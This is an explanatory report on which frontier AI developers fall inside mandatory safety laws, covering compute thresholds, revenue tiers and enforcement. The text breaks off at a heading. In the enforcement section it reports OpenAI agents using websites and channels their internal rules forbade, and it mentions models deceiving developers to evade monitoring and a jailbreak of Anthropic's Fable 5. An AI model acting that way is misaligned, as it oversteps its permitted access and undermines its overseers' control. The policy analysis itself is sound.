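# The regulatory perimeter of frontier AI: which developers mandatory safety rules cover and why some stay outside

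## What is a regulatory perimeter, and why does a safety law need one?

A regulatory perimeter is the line between those who must obey a set of rules and those who need not. The term is common in financial regulation. In Britain, the perimeter covers the activities for which a firm needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), as HM Treasury (2025) defines it in the record of a meeting with the FCA. *Lessons from the History of the U.S. Regulatory Perimeter* (Vardoulakis, Kudiya and colleagues, 2021) describes a "legal cordon" around banking. Firms inside it may do a bank's business and must accept supervision, while other firms may do only what ordinary commercial law allows.

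AI safety laws now draw lines of this kind around the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Washington think tank CSIS compared several such frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that they largely agree on the duties (publishing a safety plan, looking for dangerous capabilities, and reducing the risk) but differ on what to govern.

Finance is the usual comparison because it has a long record of setting and revising regulatory perimeters. Vardoulakis and colleagues trace the American banking perimeter back to 1791 and find that activity has always escaped it, typically because firms outside it began to offer what banks offer without bearing a bank's costs. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, likens the oversight of frontier AI to bank regulation before the crash of 2008, and an article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering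 an industry body for AI based on the financial model. But a bank charter brings privileges as well as burdens, so a firm may want to be inside the perimeter, whereas a developer needs no charter to train a model and a safety law mostly imposes obligations on it.

### Models, compute and weights

An AI model is a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) together with an architecture that fixes how they combine. In training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at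 full speed. At that rate, one chip would take about ten thousand years to perform 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law.

"Frontier model" is a looser term, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still finds no agreed definition. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on the question in 2023, say it can mean either a model at or beyond the current cutting edge or any model above a certain level of danger. A dangerous model that has fallen behind the cutting edge counts only under the second meaning. Toner and Fist prefer the first for regulation because governments know least about what the newest models can do. The definitions share the idea of a highly capable general-purpose model, and several American laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training compute.

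Some developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights so anyone can download and run the model. Others keep the weights and let customers use the model only through an online interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this arrangement "closed-weight". The difference matters for the perimeter because the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it, or for what.

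### Coverage, duties and enforcement

Whom a law covers, what it requires of them, and whether anyone enforces it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The statement that a state "regulates frontier AI" can be true because its law covers frontier developers, even if the law requires very little of them and there is very little enforcement.

When a law lets developers write their own safety plans, a company can be well inside the perimeter and have few duties beyond producing a document. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This is a fair warning about such laws, but it looks too strong as a worldwide claim, because the EU AI Act requires developers in its upper tier, general-purpose AI models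 with systemic risk, to assess and mitigate that risk.

Enforcement can be missing too. Mehta proposes a system for reporting AI incidents but concedes that the two American agencies he would put in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no mandate to demand such reports or to enforce anything. A rule can also fail because of how its perimeter is drawn. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies did nothing and outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was exempt or breaking the rule.

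ARI (2026) alleges that the reverse also happens, with the Trump administration regularly holding back releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, the government is exercising power without a perimeter, and no developer can work out beforehand whether it will be next. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the legal research group LawAI, explains that when a statute is vague in this way, cautious companies do more than it requires, others break it unintentionally, and the public pays for the litigation and gets less protection. A regulator also needs a clear perimeter, at least to know where to send its staff.

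Any definite line produces odd results. Under the British rules that HM Treasury describes, a loan of less than £25,000 to a sole trader falls inside the perimeter, but the same loan to a limited company does not. In March 2026, the FCA said that a person who asks a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with a financial decision is not receiving regulated advice and currently has no recourse to the financial ombudsman. A language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter, even if the chatbot runs on the same model.

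### Two kinds of error

A safety law either covers a developer or doesn't, even though risk varies by degree. The law can therefore cover developers whose models threaten nobody (lawyers call such a rule overinclusive) or leave out developers whose models are dangerous (underinclusive).

Ten invented developers illustrate the trade-off between the errors. Suppose we knew, for each one, how much harm to outsiders safety rules would avert each year and how much compliance would cost. Covering a developer is worthwhile when the harm averted exceeds the cost of compliance, which is true here of A, B, D, F and I. But the lawmaker cannot see the harm and has to draw the line by training compute.

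| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Harm averted ($m a year) | Compliance cost ($m a year) | Line at 10^26 | Line at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | 90 | 10 | covered | covered |
| B | 2.5 × 10^26 | 60 | 10 | covered | covered |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 | 8 | covered needlessly | covered needlessly |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | 30 | 6 | missed | covered |
| E | 5 × 10^25 | 3 | 5 | rightly out | covered needlessly |
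| F | 3 × 10^25 | 25 | 5 | missed | covered |
| G | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 4 | rightly out | covered needlessly |
| H | 8 × 10^24 | 1 | 3 | rightly out | rightly out |
| I | 5 × 10^24 | 6 | 3 | missed | missed |
| J | 10^24 | 1 | 3 | rightly out | rightly out |

The high line burdens one harmless developer and misses three dangerous ones, while the low line burdens three harmless developers and misses one dangerous one. No line on the compute scale would classify all ten correctly, because C, which is harmless, ranks above D and F, which are dangerous, and E, also harmless, ranks between them. Developer C might be a company that trained an enormous model and uses it only to translate its own manuals. Developer I might be a small laboratory whose cheap open-weight model is good at biology.

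With these figures, the low line is better. It averts $213 million of harm at a cost of $48 million, a net gain of $165 million. The high line averts $154 million at a cost of $28 million, a net gain of $126 million. A lawmaker with perfect knowledge would cover only the five developers worth covering, for a net gain of $177 million. Covering all ten to be sure of including developer I would yield $164 million, slightly less than the low line.

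The ranking depends on how much compliance costs. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 brings in D, E, F and G, which together add $59 million of averted harm and $20 million of cost. If compliance were three times as expensive for everyone, the added cost would be $60 million, and the higher line would be better by $1 million. Whom the rules should cover therefore depends partly on what they require, and two people who agree on every risk in the table can still disagree about the line because they disagree about how burdensome the duties are.

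### Why lawmakers use proxies

In practice, nobody knows in advance how much harm a model will cause. The danger depends partly on what the model can do and partly on things that have nothing to do with its developer: how many people want to misuse it, whether the same technology helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, something they can measure that tends to rise and fall with the harm.

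Heim and Koessler explain the reasoning for using training compute as a proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error on the training task. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these relationships is perfect, and the imprecision accumulates. For illustration, if each were a correlation of 0.8 and each stage depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or only about 0.51.

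Regulators would find it hard to use capability itself as the threshold, largely because of timing. Bommasani and colleagues assess a measure by when it becomes available, how hard it is to take, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips may be able to confirm the figure. User numbers are not available until release, and capability tests require a finished model, so they cannot trigger a duty to guard the weights against theft during training. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, so a threshold in that region excludes most small firms without an explicit exemption.

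The usual objection to proxies is that people start to manipulate them. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many customers split large payments into smaller ones to stay below that amount. They expect AI developers to become similarly inventive about how they count compute. Heim and Koessler are less worried. They argue that, with a given training method, a developer that cuts its compute also gets a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately lower a benchmark score and lose almost nothing. This argument holds only while training methods stay the same, and they accept that better algorithms gradually deliver the same capability for less compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that compute served regulators well when progress came from ever larger training runs, because those runs needed scarce chips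 and energy, and a government could see who was building what by watching those supplies.

On Heim and Koessler's account, cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties. Crossing a compute threshold can reasonably oblige a developer to notify the government and test its model, but expensive safeguards should wait for the test results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute only as an initial filter.

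### The parts of a scope rule

A scope rule is the part of a law that sets its perimeter. It has to name the unit the law regulates, which may be a model, a company or a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers rather than the more familiar choices, models and uses. The law must also define what the chosen unit includes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) would limit "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture, and notes that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model. A law that regulates models therefore needs to make clear who is responsible if such a filter fails.

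A perimeter also needs a trigger, the fact that brings a unit inside it. The trigger can be an amount of compute, a level of revenue, a demonstrated capability, or designation, in which a regulator names a firm or model case by case. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to match the trigger to the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one aimed at misuse, and user numbers suit one that addresses how much of society relies on a model. They caution against ordinary measures of company size, since a small firm can build a very influential model (their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and a large firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

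A law can also combine triggers, and the effect depends on whether it joins them with "or" or "and". An early draft of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models of similar performance. The final text covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. The draft's test would cover more developers as methods improve, while the final test would exclude more of them as computing gets cheaper. Among the ten invented developers, adding a revenue test to the high line with "and" could release C, but it could never bring in D or F.

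A law also needs a territorial link between the developer and the jurisdiction, such as an office, a sale or a number of local users. The choice of link also affects which systems the law covers. Mehta observes that rules attached to products bind mainly at release, so a system that a laboratory builds only for its own use stays largely outside any formal regime, even though it may be the laboratory's most capable.

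The rule also includes exemptions. Toner and Fist contrast a narrow definition that allows developers to be added with a broad one that exempts developers who can show that they don't belong. The EU AI Act combines elements of both. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under such a law, C would have to argue for its own exemption. Nobody at I has any reason to come forward, so the regulator would have to find it.

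## Which laws bind frontier AI developers now, and whom do they cover?

In December 2026, four sets of rules bind the developers of frontier models: the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's measures on generative AI services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the heaviest duties in the Illinois law do not apply until 2028. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a frontier AI statute. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only by agreement with the developers.

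The three state laws are close relatives. The others differ from them, and from one another, in what they measure and what they regulate.

| Law | Trigger | Unit | Revenue condition | Start date | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (an indication) | Model | None | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | AI Office of the European Commission |
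| EU, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or designation | Model | None | As above | The same, plus testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | AI Office |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | Developer of such a model | Over $500 million a year for the upper tier | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; for the upper tier, also a safety framework | Attorney General (the Office of Emergency Services receives reports) |
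| New York | More than 10^26 operations | Developer of such a model | As in California | **Not yet in force:** 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for the upper tier | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Developer of such a model | As in California | **Not yet in force:** 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for the upper tier | Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
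| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus risk criteria | AI system | None for the safety duties | In force since 22 January 2026 | Risk management plan, user protection, reports to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Service | None | In force since 15 August 2023 | Lawful training data and control of content; for some services, a security assessment and a filing | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |

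### Europe's two lines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition leaves room for argument, the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that add a compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only an indication, and a model that took ten times as much compute but can only transcribe speech is still outside the definition.

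The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself and has more legal weight. Above it, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if it plans to contest the presumption.

Developers in the lower tier must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers in the upper tier must also address risks of large-scale harm, which the Commission says include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

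The two compute thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. If the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, then those for a run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000. The lower tier therefore includes companies with no prospect of building a frontier model. This fits the purpose of the lower-tier duties, since a copyright holder has the same interest in a small model's training data as in a large one's. But someone who knows that the AI Act covers a developer, and not which tier applies, knows very little about that developer's safety duties.

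### Two tiers in the American states

California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Planned operations count too, so a company can qualify on the first day of a training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

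New York's legislature originally defined large developers by compute. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced that definition with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same two tiers in Illinois.

Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must list a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use, but it need not address the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious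 injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees in safety roles who report such a risk to the authorities.

The main safety duties apply only to the upper tier, large frontier developers. Each must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about that danger, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer must also have an internal channel for safety staff to raise concerns anonymously.

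Large frontier developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This partly addresses Mehta's complaint that rules attached to products miss systems a laboratory keeps for itself. New York's version is slightly stricter because the regulator must agree to any schedule other than quarterly.

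SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

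The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

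A large frontier developer must write its own framework and then follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This makes promises that used to be voluntary enforceable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

The penalty clause in SB 53 covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same limit. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a Californian frontier developer of any size. Otherwise, these laws cover a company with a very large model and modest revenue, but its compliance is mostly voluntary in practice unless the attorney general finds another statute to use.

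### What New York and Illinois add

New York shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. This period can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The disclosure statement is the bigger new requirement. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing one and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes.

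The filed statements guard against the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues found under New York's earlier AI rule. With them, the regulator knows who has accepted the law and can ask why another company with an enormous model is missing. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

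Illinois also requires disclosure statements from large frontier developers from January 2027, and its 72-hour deadline matches New York's (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first state to require independent audits. The audits and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that a newly covered developer gets 90 days from the date it first qualifies. For example, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April.

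An outside auditor checks whether the developer complied with the framework requirements. This does not by itself show whether the framework was good, although an auditor with access to the company may notice if it was not.

RAISE covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. Crowell & Moring conclude that a developer is subject to the three state laws if users in California, New York or Illinois can access its models, which takes in effectively every major frontier developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly describe the statutes as a de facto national standard. That seems right for companies with American offices and customers. The laws may also apply to a foreign laboratory with no staff or assets in the United States, even though the attorney general has no practical way to collect a fine from it.

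### South Korea and China

South Korea's Act and its enforcement decree have applied since 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The three areas they regulate are high-impact AI, generative AI and high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Only the rules for high-performance AI are frontier rules. Korean officials presented these safety obligations as the first of their kind in the world. The claim holds among individual countries, but the EU's upper-tier duties had already applied for more than five months.

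Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold for safety duties as a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. Operators of systems above it may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes a draft government notice that adds risk-based criteria, so exceeding the compute threshold is probably not enough to trigger these duties. If a system has to meet both tests, some systems above 10^26 FLOP will have no safety duties in Korea even though their developers have duties in California.

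South Korea's fines are very small, with a maximum of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failings such as ignoring a minister's order to correct a violation, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea’s Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. A frontier developer that complies in Korea presumably does so to stay on good terms with the government or to protect its reputation.

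China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, regardless of their compute or revenue. They therefore cover a small firm with a modest chatbot but not a laboratory that trains a huge model and uses it only for its own research. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, keep prohibited content out of the model's answers and label generated images and video. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

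The Measures are therefore mandatory and cover many companies, and Chinese companies take them seriously. But they mainly control the content that services provide to the public. A Chinese developer can comply without examining whether its model would help someone attack a power grid, so being covered by the Measures does not by itself make a company subject to a frontier safety law.

### Two developers, law by law

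Developer A, the largest of the ten invented developers, trained its model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $3 billion a year and sells a chatbot everywhere, including mainland China. An American laboratory is unlikely to sell there, but this assumption puts A above every trigger.

In Europe, A must notify the Commission, test its model, mitigate systemic risks, and meet the lower tier's copyright and documentation duties. California already requires a published framework, risk summaries with each release and quarterly summaries on internal use. On 1 January 2027, A will need a disclosure statement in New York and another in Illinois. A year later, Illinois will also require its own framework and the first audit. Korea requires a risk management plan if A's system also meets the risk criteria. In China, A must pass the security assessment and file its algorithm before launching the chatbot.

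Much of this overlaps, and one good safety framework could probably serve all three states, but the reporting deadlines differ. If A learns on 1 March 2028 of a critical safety incident that puts nobody in imminent danger, it has until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois and until 16 March to tell California. In practice, A will work to the shorter deadline and send all three states the same report.

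The possible fines vary far more than the duties. The AI Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, that maximum is about $90 million. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million in California and $3 million in New York.

Developer I is the small laboratory whose cheap open-weight model is good at biology. Training the model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above Europe's lower threshold and below every other compute trigger. This example assumes that the developer runs no public service in China. California, New York, Illinois and Korea impose no frontier duties on it. More revenue would not change that, because the American revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed 10^26 FLOP.

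The EU's law is the only one that covers Developer I, one of the five developers worth covering in the earlier table. Because its model is open, the developer is exempt from most of the documentation requirements. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it does not have to test the model's capabilities related to pathogens. The Commission could change that by designating the model as one with systemic risk, but it would first have to learn about the model.

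### How far Europe has used its powers

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models started on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is probably the better one, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model developers and followed the process at first hand.

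The first of two sets of requests concerned safety and security, including external evaluations and how developers monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that developers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions about their additional duties.

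The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The duty had existed for a year, yet these lower-tier companies, which the AI Office evidently considered covered, had shown no visible sign of complying. The AI Office went looking for them, which nobody did under the old New York rule.

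When the AI Office requests information, it has to state a legal basis and a deadline, and it warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

The Commission's public language became harsher in September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had used websites and communication channels that internal rules forbade. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers at a press briefing on 11 September to get their house in order, and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments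 so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it.

These accounts describe questions and a warning, but no fine or forced withdrawal. Five or six weeks is very little time for a new regulator, so it would be unfair to infer weakness from the lack of penalties. The incidents were enough for an official in Brussels to mention a recall, whereas in California incidents like these might not have been reportable unless someone was hurt or an agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes.

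### Fable 5 and federal action without a scope rule

The most forceful American intervention of 2026 came from the federal government rather than from a state safety law. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law can reach foreigners in the United States because it may treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Rather than sort its users by nationality, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

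Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version with safeguards, and Mythos 5 was a restricted release with some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The National Law Review called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

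The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is striking because no American frontier AI statute requires developers to get approval for a model.

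The government reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release that year. If ARI is right that the administration regularly holds back frontier models, the two cases are part of a pattern. Unlike an export directive, which is a legal order that a company can identify and perhaps challenge, informal pressure of this kind may leave nothing to take to court.

This approach has some merit. A jailbreak can appear weeks after release, and no compute or revenue threshold would have detected it. The government could act on the specific danger without waiting for a legislature, and it acted extremely fast by the standards of regulation. By comparison, California's attorney general could have sued Anthropic over a breach of the company's own framework but has no power under SB 53 to take a model off the market.

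But the government published no test for its decision, so it is unclear whether the trigger was the jailbreak itself, the underlying model's capability, or the number of foreigners with access. The EU can also designate individual models, but the AI Act lists the criteria, and a developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider. In July 2026, a competitor of Anthropic that wanted to avoid the same treatment could learn from the public record that Fable 5 had passed, but not which standard it had met.

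## How does a training-compute threshold sort developers, and where does it fail?

With a compute threshold, developers at least avoid the uncertainty that Anthropic's competitors faced after the Fable 5 episode. A company can calculate before training whether a model will cross 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and a regulator with the same inputs should get roughly the same answer.

### Estimating training compute

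A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. During training, every parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. About four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs about this many operations:

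C = 6 × N × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this rule for large language models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a fraction of the parameters. For those models, N is the number of parameters active per token.

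A model with 49 billion active parameters requires 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations per training token, so it reaches 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 340 trillion. Training on 34 trillion tokens is realistic, since two of the small models that the Commission examined when it set its lower threshold had trained on 36 trillion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's entire stock of ordinary text, so reaching 340 trillion with such text is not realistic. A developer could train this model on 36 trillion tokens and have a strong product at about a tenth of the American threshold.

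These sums cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. They also depend on using the right N. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, someone who used that number with the same 34 trillion tokens would get 2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that California's law applied.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

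Developers in the EU may use either method, or another, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it pays less for the same number of operations.

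### What goes into the total

The AI Act's upper threshold applies to cumulative compute, which the Commission generally takes to include all computation that adds to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples of synthetic data (training text written by a model) and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. For the lower threshold of 10^23, only computation that directly updates the parameters counts.

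California's compute threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York copied this definition almost word for word, and notes that later training can push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not.

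| Computation | EU, upper threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not addressed |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not addressed |
| Training another model whose outputs the new model learns from | Need not count | Not addressed |
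| Testing, and experiments that fail | Need not count | Not addressed |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

In the EU, a developer must estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If it expects to stay below the threshold, it must still monitor compute use for as long as the model is in development or on the market, because later training could push the total above the threshold.

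### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission does not want each of them to take on a developer's duties, so it proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the one-third limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the upper-tier duties.

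The rule is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. But a small modification can greatly affect safety. Fine-tuning the 49-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of laboratory protocols would take about 3 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the amount that would make the company a provider.

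The rule also leaves a gap near the upper threshold. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model that used 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 2.5 × 10^24 of its own. The resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations in total, above the threshold. The company is probably not a provider, because it added only 31 per cent of the original compute, and the original developer never crossed the threshold. Read literally, the guidelines give nobody upper-tier duties for this model. The Commission could still decide otherwise, because it treats the one-third figure as indicative.

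California has no equivalent rule. SB 53 covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. A company that downloads such a model and trains it a little further has not used that much compute itself, so the law probably doesn't cover it, although the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered.

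### The case for compute

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make the fullest legal case for using training compute. Like Heim and Koessler, they value it because it tends to rise with performance, it is known early, outsiders can check it, and small developers can't afford enough of it to reach a high threshold. They also stress that developers can't train a model without compute, and that it is a quantity rather than a judgement.

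The most useful property of training compute is probably that developers can estimate it in advance. They reserve chips months ahead, so under the AI Act they are expected to know beforehand whether a model will exceed the threshold. Training compute also combines model size with the quantity of data, so lawmakers need only one threshold where they might have needed two.

A regulator with access to a company's records, or its cloud provider's, can check the chip-hours used to train a model. Outsiders usually have to infer training compute from what the company discloses, which gets harder as more of the total comes from private synthetic data and later training.

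### Distillation

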